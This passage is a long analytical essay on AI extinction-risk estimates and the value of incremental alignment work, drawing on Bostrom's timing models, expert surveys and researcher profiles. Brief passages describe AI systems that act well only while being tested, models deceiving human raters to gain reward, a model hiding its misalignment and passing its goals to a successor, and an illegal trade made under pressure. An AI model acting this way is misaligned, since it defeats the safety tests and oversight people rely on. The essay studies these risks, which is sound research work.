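The difference comes from assuming that a year of research would remove a tenth of the risk in both cases. Lowering the risk from 95% to 85.5% takes 1.7 bits, and lowering it from 10% to 9% takes only 0.17, so this assumes that a year produces ten times as many bits when alignment is hard. A pessimist who thinks researchers have no idea how to proceed would probably expect fewer bits when alignment is hard. They might still want the delay if governments would use the year to set up safeguards that don't depend on alignment, or if it gave people time to find a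 better theory.

The table also omits cost. A unit of engineering might be one research team, while a year's delay could require an agreement between rival governments. If a campaign for such an agreement cost as much as one unit of engineering, it would need about a 12% chance of success to be the better choice, even with a p(doom) of 95% and a year's delay that removed a tenth of the risk.

How long AI development can be delayed depends on politics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out plans for different levels of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of extensive safety work and a slow, controlled transition. Action by the American government might secure one to three years. A leading company that had to rely on its own lead over competitors would have two to nine months.

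Even a p(doom) as low as 10% is a weak argument against slowing down. Under the assumption less favourable to delay at that level, a one-year delay still raises the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points, nine times the improvement Gowers had in mind. An optimist might reasonably support a treaty if it were easy to get.

### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

One year is an arbitrary length for a delay. Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait before superintelligence is launched. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years, by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and that a failed one would kill everybody. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk of failure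 below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

When waiting is possible, safety work gradually lowers the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. Life expectancy is greatest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

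The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula and determines only how long the risk takes to reach that level. The waits in the table follow from Bostrom's formula.

| Share of the AI risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
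| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently a misprint.)

If safety work makes no progress, waiting a few years achieves nothing. The best choice in the model is then to launch immediately, or never to launch if the risk is above 97%. Someone reasoning this way can get from "alignment is hard" to "never build it" only if they have a very high p(doom) and believe that safety work is close to useless.

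Better engineering can also strengthen the case for delay. According to the model, at a starting risk of 50%, people who expect safety work to remove 1% of the risk each year should launch at once. If research improves enough to remove 10% a year, they should wait more than nine years, because each year of delay then removes more of the risk. A further improvement to 50% a year shortens the wait to about four years.

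Such high risks come out as acceptable mainly because the calculation assumes an average of 1,400 more years of life after a successful launch and counts only people who are already alive. If a successful launch extended average remaining life to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never would be 33%. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the wait increases from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and progress is 1%.

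Adding up years of life also raises a moral problem. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. The model therefore treats a 96% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 96% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would surely reject that plan, even though it increases average life expectancy.

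Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, but the same kind of calculation shows how much they could change the answer. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 0.9%. That takes 38 years from a starting risk of 50%, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's model, and 22 years from a starting risk of 10%, where his model recommends no wait. So two people who agree on p(doom) and the pace of research can still disagree by decades about delay if one gives more weight to future generations.

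The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest after a system capable of superintelligence first exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He would move quickly to that point and then pause, usually for a few months or years. He also warns that a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse another one when they need it. Development may move to secret or military projects, or better chips and algorithms may accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

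Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A late pause would be difficult for the companies involved. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and that competition leaves little room for one company to stop alone.

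### When better engineering could increase the risk

All these comparisons treat engineering as harmless. Wei Dai, who has long written about neglected alignment problems, questions this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they might deploy the AI before it is solved. Solving a legible problem may therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

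Suppose an illegible problem carries a 40% risk of catastrophe today, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Leaders will deploy the AI once researchers solve a legible problem. If that takes five years, the illegible risk at deployment will be 23.6%. If better engineering shortens it to two years, the illegible risk will be 32.4%. The engineering succeeds, but p(doom) is nearly nine percentage points higher because research on the illegible problem has had three fewer years.

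Now suppose that leaders would deploy after three years whether or not the legible problem was solved, and that leaving it unsolved adds an independent 20% risk. Solving it in time lowers the total risk from 43% to 29%. If we don't know which kind of leaders we have, solving the problem quickly does harm on balance only if the chance that they would have waited is above about 62%.

One commenter doubted that they would wait. About a week after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with its maker, xAI. Another commenter distrusted any argument against a direct improvement that relies on other people reacting badly to it, and said the standard reply is "good things are good". Dai answered that researchers who make AI more capable could use the same defence, since they too want a system that is both safe and capable in the end.

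Dai reconstructs a different reply from Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, to gain the knowledge and skills they need for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable models. In the example, if solving the legible problem early doubled the pace of work on the illegible one, from 10% a year to about 20%, the risk from the illegible problem after two years would be 26%, and most of the harm would disappear. One commenter claimed the opposite, that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

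Dai advises making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he adds that decision-makers should learn to expect important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. If they did, solving the visible problems would no longer be enough to persuade them to deploy AI.

Developers may also accept more risk than is good for humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) warns that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles. Suppose a developer will launch an AI once the risk of catastrophe is below 30%. A technique that lowers the risk from 40% to 25% would then cause a launch that wouldn't otherwise have happened, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the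 developer would have launched at 40% anyway, the same technique lowers the risk by 15 percentage points.

False assurance can do harm without making a system any safer. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system is equally likely to have any of seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Its chance of failing a safety test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If the system passes one test, the average risk falls to about 20%, because a dangerous system would probably have failed.

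But suppose the dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that every system passes. Passing is then no evidence of safety, and the average risk is still 50%. A developer who believed the test was sound would think the risk was 20% and might launch. If engineers made the test harder to cheat, some of the dangerous systems would fail it, and the developer would have a reason to wait.

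## What surveys show about the two beliefs

A survey that covered both beliefs should show whether people who think an AI catastrophe is likely also tend to think incremental alignment work is useless. Most survey researchers have asked only about the risk, and a few have asked only about the work. Some have asked respondents to estimate the risk twice, under different assumptions about what people do to prevent it, and their results come closest to measuring both beliefs.

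### Fear of AI and respect for safety work

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite the paper's title, its results contain no probabilities. The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

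| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

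Safety researchers and people in industry differed by two points on whether the risks are overstated. They hardly differed on whether safety work is a waste of time, and the industry group viewed it slightly more favorably. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field did not ask what extra safety work would achieve. Someone might think that the work wastes nobody's time but won't change the outcome. Safety researchers also made up about 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

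### What safety researchers think of their own field

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into addressing various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power. When attendees chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

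So a group whose typical member put the risk at one in four did not particularly want to expand technical work. They may still have thought it useful, since the question was about additional resources, and some respondents explained that they had favoured whatever seemed most neglected. The question was also ambiguous. One attendee guessed that some people had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed that more for one cause meant less for another.

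The organisers' summary doesn't compare each person's risk estimate with their views on resources, but it does relate both to when people expected AGI. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25 between the expected date and the risk estimate). People who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards more resources for addressing misalignment, while the rest leaned towards fewer. These results don't show whether people with higher risk estimates wanted more alignment work, because differences in the expected date account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

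In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on the work rather than the risk. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop describe the survey in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Almost all the respondents were recruited through a post on LessWrong. They generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, and they doubted that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. Yet they still preferred the field's incremental work. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and about interpretability, followed by other ways of improving present-day systems, and least enthusiastic about theory.

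Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like testing and interpretability because progress there is quick, visible and prestigious. They conclude that the field should try more neglected approaches, which is what AE Studio wants to do. But researchers might say that the field is off track because it is too small or too slow, in which case more of the same work would help. The belief that the field is off track therefore doesn't settle whether more of that work would be useful.

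Some people reject partial progress altogether. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked forum readers in June to vote on whether partially aligned AIs would keep their values when they reflected on them. One commenter replied that partial alignment hardly made sense, because an AI is either inside an "alignment basin", where reflection keeps its values good, or outside it, where reflection will almost certainly destroy them. Another voter worried that an incomplete solution could backfire, and preferred control (restricting what an AI can do, whatever its goals) as a stopgap that might gain a few years.

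Someone can believe in such a basin and still think incremental research is useful. The basin is only a threshold for the finished AI, and in Christiano's derivation of the logistic curve, better research raises the chance of success despite a threshold. Brazilek and colleagues did not ask for anyone's p(doom), so we can't tell from their polls whether pessimists are more likely to believe in a basin.

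### Asking for the risk with and without the work

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, 75 of whom responded. It mainly covers which kinds of catastrophe the researchers considered most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was about 10%. The median rose to about 25% when they were asked to assume that AI safety and governance would receive no further money or work from people in the longtermist, effective altruist and rationalist communities.

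These are estimates of R₁ and R₀, the risk with the expected work and the risk without it (although R₀ here leaves out only the work of certain communities). The means were 23% and 32%, so on average the respondents expected these communities to lower the risk by about nine percentage points, or more than a quarter. Many of them were judging work like their own, which gave them an obvious reason to think well of it. The nine points also include the effect of governance work, and they are an estimate of the effect of all the communities' work, not of adding a little more.

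In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). Both questions were about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first asked for the chance of this happening because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and the second asked for the chance of it happening because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

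For the first question, respondents were told to compare our future with that of a world that had made an enormous research effort before AGI arrived, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years. Their answers are therefore rough estimates of how much risk such an effort would remove. The median was 20%, against 30% for the second question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. This suggests that respondents expected a quarter to a third of the risk from misaligned AI to remain even after all that research.

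Some explained in their comments that they thought developers might ignore a solution or apply it badly, that safe systems would always be less capable and would lose out to unsafe ones, or that alignment might be impossible. One respondent, who answered 15% and 30%, would have given nearly equal answers if the ten thousand researchers had built the AI themselves instead of handing a blueprint to someone else.

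The individual answers are more informative than the averages. The table groups some of the commenters by their answer to the second question.

| Chance of a drastic loss from AI not doing what was intended | Chance of a drastic loss from too little technical research |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15%, 25% |
| 50% | 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 96% | 98% |

Four people put the risk from misaligned AI at 50%, but their answers about research differed by up to a factor of five. The two most pessimistic people in the table differed just as much. One thought a vast research effort could prevent almost all of the loss, while the other thought research was necessary but far from sufficient.

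This is the most direct survey evidence that people with the same risk estimate can expect very different things from technical work. It comes from only a few people, who did not all read the questions the same way. The person who answered 10% and 50% had counted futures in which nobody builds advanced AI, and said a narrower reading would lower the 50% to about 15%. An effort on this scale also differs greatly from incremental engineering. Someone might answer 98% because they think only a long theoretical programme would help and better versions of today's methods would achieve nothing.

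In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about more modest efforts. Their Delphi study ran between September and November 2025 and let experts see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less than doom. They gave estimates for one scenario in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk, and another in which they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The percentages are averages across the experts who rated each risk.

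| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts thought practical measures would remove nearly half of the risk from misalignment, a reduction of about one bit. But the measures could include laws and company policies as well as engineering, and the description was so brief that experts may have imagined different sets of measures.

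Saeri and colleagues point out that they did not ask how tractable each risk was, and that the largest risks may have fallen furthest only because they had further to fall. The last column partly adjusts for this. Competition between developers had the lowest starting estimate of the five and fell by the largest proportion, so the experts may have thought it easier to reduce. However, the estimates are very uncertain, and different experts rated different risks.

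The same experts estimated each risk under both scenarios, so anyone could use the study's public data to check whether the pessimists expected the measures to remove a smaller share of the risk. The paper reports only averages and combined distributions.

### Two camps or a wide spread?

Field found two clusters of beliefs, which he calls the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. These correlations don't show that people fall into two groups, since they would look much the same if people were spread evenly between the two views. Ratings of whether the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if they had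 divided evenly among the five answers. This rules out two equal camps at the extremes, though there could still be two milder ones.

Numerical estimates are mostly spread out, with a long tail of high ones. At the February 2026 summit they ranged from 5% to 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and a smaller cluster was at 50% or above. Half of all respondents gave estimates between 14% and 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, a gap we would expect if most people give low estimates and a minority give very high ones.

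Lists of famous people's estimates seem more polarised. Even so, seven of the eleven people listed by Grey and Segerie give estimates between 10% and 50%, three give estimates above 80%, and only Yann LeCun gives one below 10%. Such lists probably over-represent extreme estimates, because people usually get onto them by being well known, and giving a striking number helps.

The scale of a graph can also create peaks. Suppose people's log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of three bits. A graph of their answers in bits has one peak, at 50%, but a graph in percentages has two, near 0% and 100%, because each further bit towards the ends covers a smaller range of percentages and the answers pile up there. Two peaks appear whenever the standard deviation is above about two bits. A histogram with two peaks is therefore weak evidence that the respondents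 belong to two schools of thought.

Some studies deliberately recruit two opposing camps, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the 22 participants in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Other disagreements may come from unstated conditions. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. When a question doesn't specify the speed, two people could differ fivefold just because they assume different speeds.

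How expert estimates are distributed matters to anyone who defers to them. Someone who trusts LeCun and Yampolskiy equally will expect almost no benefit from a little progress. If they instead give equal weight to all 59 people at the summit and treat each estimate as possibly the true risk, the mean is 34% and the standard deviation is 24 points. In the hidden-difficulty model, this disagreement lowers the expected effect of extra work by only about 26%.

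### Who answers, and who has already left

Survey results depend heavily on who takes part. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before a Harvard event on AI risk and found a median estimate of about 50%, ten times the median AI researchers gave to a nearly identical question in 2023. Part of the gap may come from the word "unimpeded", which appeared only in the Harvard question, and from AI progress between the two surveys, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are also unusually likely to be worried about it. General surveys of AI researchers may be biased in the same direction because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, people who think the subject is silly may not bother to reply.

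Surveys of similar groups can produce different estimates. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% for a drastic loss from misaligned AI. The researchers Clarke and colleagues had surveyed nine months earlier gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, which should be more likely. One possible reason is that MIRI staff, who put the risk at 80% on average, made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, but only 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. The form of the question may also have mattered, because people in the earlier survey chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

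The summit had a similar problem. One researcher complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, circulated memos by prominent members of that group, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the results showed a wide range of views.

Any survey of people who already work on AI safety has a subtler problem, because their choice to do that work probably depended on both of the beliefs we want to compare. Suppose 400 people are considering a career in the field. Half think the risk is 50% and half think it is 5%. Within each half, 100 people think the field could remove a fifth of the risk and 100 think it could remove only a fiftieth, so the two beliefs are unrelated among these 400.

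| Belief about the risk | Share the field could remove | Expected reduction | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A fifth | 10 points | Yes |
| 50% | A fiftieth | 1 point | Yes |
| 5% | A fifth | 1 point | Yes |
| 5% | A fiftieth | 0.1 points | No |

If people join the field only when they expect a reduction in risk of at least one percentage point, everyone in it who thinks the risk is low believes the work is effective, but only half of those who think the risk is high do. A survey of the field would find a correlation of −0.5 between the risk estimate and the belief that the work is effective. Pessimism would appear to make people doubt alignment research, even though the two beliefs were unrelated among the original 400.

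People also leave the field. If the pessimists who expect little from the work give up and campaign for a treaty instead, everyone who remains thinks the field could remove a fifth of the risk. The correlation then disappears, and the survey overstates how promising the work seems to people who have considered it. We can't tell from a survey of current researchers which of these distortions is larger.

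Surveying AI researchers in general avoids some of this but includes people who have thought less about the subject. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism about risk. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. A better study would follow the same people for years, including those who leave the field, and repeatedly ask them about the risk and the value of more work.

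### Are the numbers reliable enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no survey can make these probabilities reliable enough to inform public policy. In 2026 they republished their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the estimates had become no more rigorous since. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. We also have no theory for calculating the risk, as we do for asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing it as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

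Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using the numbers. A government that restricts the release of openly available models, for example, burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the restriction, and it owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. Narayanan advises the expert panel that produced the 2% and 10% figures.

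The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives their argument some support. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) took part. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. Strong evidence for a particular figure might have brought their estimates closer together.

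One reply is that surveys measure what experts believe, which is worth knowing even if the experts are wrong. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages measure expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She thinks at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Critics in the same article suggested that funding from effective altruists might have influenced her questions.

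Another reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and that many decisions don't require an accurate number. A reader of one discussion of these surveys remarked that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17% chance. For alignment work, the range of estimates that support the same decision is even wider. On the logistic curve, one bit of progress lowers the risk by about one percentage point or more at any p(doom) from 2% to 99%. Someone who distrusts every published estimate, but is fairly sure the true risk is in that range, could still decide that a bit of progress is worth the effort.

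They would also need to know whether a project will produce one bit or a hundredth of a bit. There are no past cases or tested theory from which to estimate that either, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to α, the effect of a unit of work on the log-odds, at least as much as to p(doom).

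## What individual researchers have said and how they changed their minds

Researchers who publish their views usually give reasons, which surveys rarely ask for. Several have also changed their minds in public, so we can check whether their opinion of incremental alignment engineering changed along with their p(doom). The table lists ten people who have commented on both, roughly from most to least pessimistic.

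| Person and date | Estimate | View of incremental engineering | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2025 | Extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly present methods | Far from enough, so governments should stop development | Researchers understand too little about such systems |
| Richard Ngo, 2025 | Below 50% | Does not reliably lower the risk | Without deeper understanding it may do harm as easily as good |
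| Holden Karnofsky, 2023 | Better than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows | Every little bit helps | The outcome could still go many different ways |
| Will MacAskill, 2025 | Somewhere around 1–40% for an AI takeover | Do many partial things at once | Many of them are easy and each helps a bit |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | 25% | Has gone extremely well | The old arguments that alignment is very hard were confused |
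| Dario Amodei, 2025–26 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Necessary, but it needs more time | AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% for extinction within ten years | Leads such work at Anthropic | Current models are well aligned, but the problem will get harder |
| David Dalrymple, 2026 | 5–8% for extinction, even without further progress on alignment | Worth more effort | Models learn what good behaviour is from human text |
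| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | 2.6% that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | Hugely important | Ordinary training will probably work, but might not |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2025 | No figure | The field already does enough | Present methods work, and people can learn from failures |

Three of the ten see little value in more incremental work. Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic on the list, Garriga-Alonso is one of the most optimistic, and Ngo thinks we are more likely to survive than not.

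### MIRI's move from research to policy

Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, think that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert a catastrophe. MIRI began a programme of engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017, but Soares wrote in December 2020 that it had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, while keeping some research going.

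Bourgon's two reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom).

Bourgon wrote that the public's reaction made the situation look a little less bleak than it had a year earlier. That reaction has nothing to do with how hard alignment is. This means MIRI turned away from alignment research while its overall outlook was slightly improving. If a high p(doom) had made the research seem useless, we would expect MIRI to have turned away as its outlook worsened.

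MIRI also thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan seemed even less likely to work. Yudkowsky's argument that small gains make almost no difference when the odds are terrible would count against this plan as much as against engineering. He and Soares also doubt engineering for a separate reason: they don't think people are intelligent enough yet to solve alignment. They would rather humanity first became smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and left the problem to the smarter people. In terms of the logistic curve, they think α is close to zero for today's researchers.

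One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change and added a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best and that regulators would need technical work on safety standards.

### Surviving by luck

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in 2023 with an idea he called "success without dignity". He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the part of the safety field that worries about takeover hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

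In Karnofsky's story, a company first builds AI of roughly human ability that does what people want. He thought this might turn out to be trivially easy or extremely hard, depending, for example, on how often human raters reward a model for fooling them and whether they judge each step of its work or only the result. Companies could improve their chances without a breakthrough by training AI watchdogs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, searching hard for inputs that make a model misbehave, or using a model's internal states in training.

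Large numbers of these safe systems would then work on the rest of the problem. They might find a cheap alignment method that also works on more capable AI, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments act. They might also fix so many security flaws that even very capable systems can't break out.

Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might pass human level so quickly that nobody has safe human-level systems to help. AI might be unable to reach human level without developing ambitious goals of its own. And a few misaligned systems might be able to destroy humanity even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each of these was less than 50% likely. This is limited reassurance, because if the objections are independent and each is just under 50% likely, there is only about a one in eight chance that all three are wrong. We might survive even if one of them is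 right, though.

One of the conditions he found encouraging has since worsened. When he wrote, companies trained models mostly to predict human text, with very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that companies would increasingly reward models for results, which gives models more opportunities to gain by deceiving people. The reasoning models companies have built since 2024 depend heavily on such rewards.

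Karnofsky compared society's response to AI with a mosquito net full of holes. Such a net is still useful, and the person under it won't necessarily catch malaria. He concluded that alignment research, security, monitoring and even good public relations all help a little. People who believe we need a miracle to survive tend to care only about gaining time and supporting exceptional thinkers. He suspected this belief appeals to people who would rather do original research than deal with politics. That doesn't fit MIRI very well, since MIRI soon chose politics and communication over research.

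The philosopher Will MacAskill has a similar view and gives an even wider range of estimates. He recommends many technical and political measures that each help a little, as long as they don't worsen other dangers such as a human coup. On the logistic curve, one bit of progress would lower a 1% risk by half a percentage point and a 40% risk by 15 points. His advice makes sense across the whole range only if many of the measures need few resources, and he does describe many of them as easy wins.

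### Two optimists with opposite advice

Bentham's Bulldog agrees with MacAskill and encourages many of his readers to look for jobs in alignment. He gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough, and supports this by quoting an essay by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks most people should leave the field.

Garriga-Alonso used to work on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, written under the name agarriga, that present methods will probably suffice. In one experiment he cites, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from colleagues, but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. In another, researchers trained a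 model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that the model didn't learn to fool the detector.

He told Hubinger that we would be in terrible shape if everyone in alignment research quit, but that current investment seemed to be working, so Anthropic's researchers should carry on and the rest of the field should do something else. He thinks the effect of all the expected work, R₀ − R₁, is large, but the marginal effect, R₁ − R₂, is small. He would rather people worked on problems such as animal suffering, the welfare of AI systems and the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

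If ordinary training has a 70% chance of being enough, there is a 30% chance we will need better methods, which is a good reason to train more researchers. Garriga-Alonso's advice makes sense if he thinks that chance is much smaller, or that the people already in the field can deal with it. He hasn't stopped altogether himself. On *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a page inviting trainees to work with him, he describes alignment as basically solved for current models, but not for future ones that may keep learning after release. He proposes experiments to find their problems in advance.

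Hubinger agreed that the present level of investment is enough for current models, but he and Garriga-Alonso disagreed about whether people will be able to keep correcting their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso thought people can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly be able to take over. Hubinger also doubted that a single new model could take over directly, but he argued that companies will use each model to help design the next, and a misaligned one could quietly pass its goals to its successor. He added that researchers might learn to detect misalignment reliably without having a good way to fix it.

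Hubinger gave less than even odds to each of the scenarios that worried him. His estimate of extinction became news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over this risk and warned that the company was racing to build something that could kill everyone. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Hubinger confirmed within minutes that he and others earnestly believed this could happen. He continued to lead research on reducing the danger.

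### When the estimate changes

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, ran a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. It started from the premise that nobody could trust advanced AI. People would treat it like uranium, keep it inside a containment system, and take out only results that came with proofs that they were correct. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

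In *Dialogue*, davidad wrote that from about 2016 to 2023 he took game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without acquiring any morals. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build capable AI involves having it learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and that this makes it far easier to get a model to behave well.

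In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he called the remaining risk unacceptable and worth more effort, although the fall in his p(doom) alone should have made extra alignment work less attractive to him. On the logistic curve, one bit of progress lowers a p(doom) of 45% by 16 percentage points, but a p(doom) of 6.5% by only 3. He still wanted tools for proving that software and hardware are safe, but much of the work he listed was incremental: better written principles for training models, better instructions, new ways to combine AI feedback with automatic checks of results, and more useful interpretability tools. His belief about what models learn from human text explains both why his p(doom) fell and why he became more hopeful about ordinary training.

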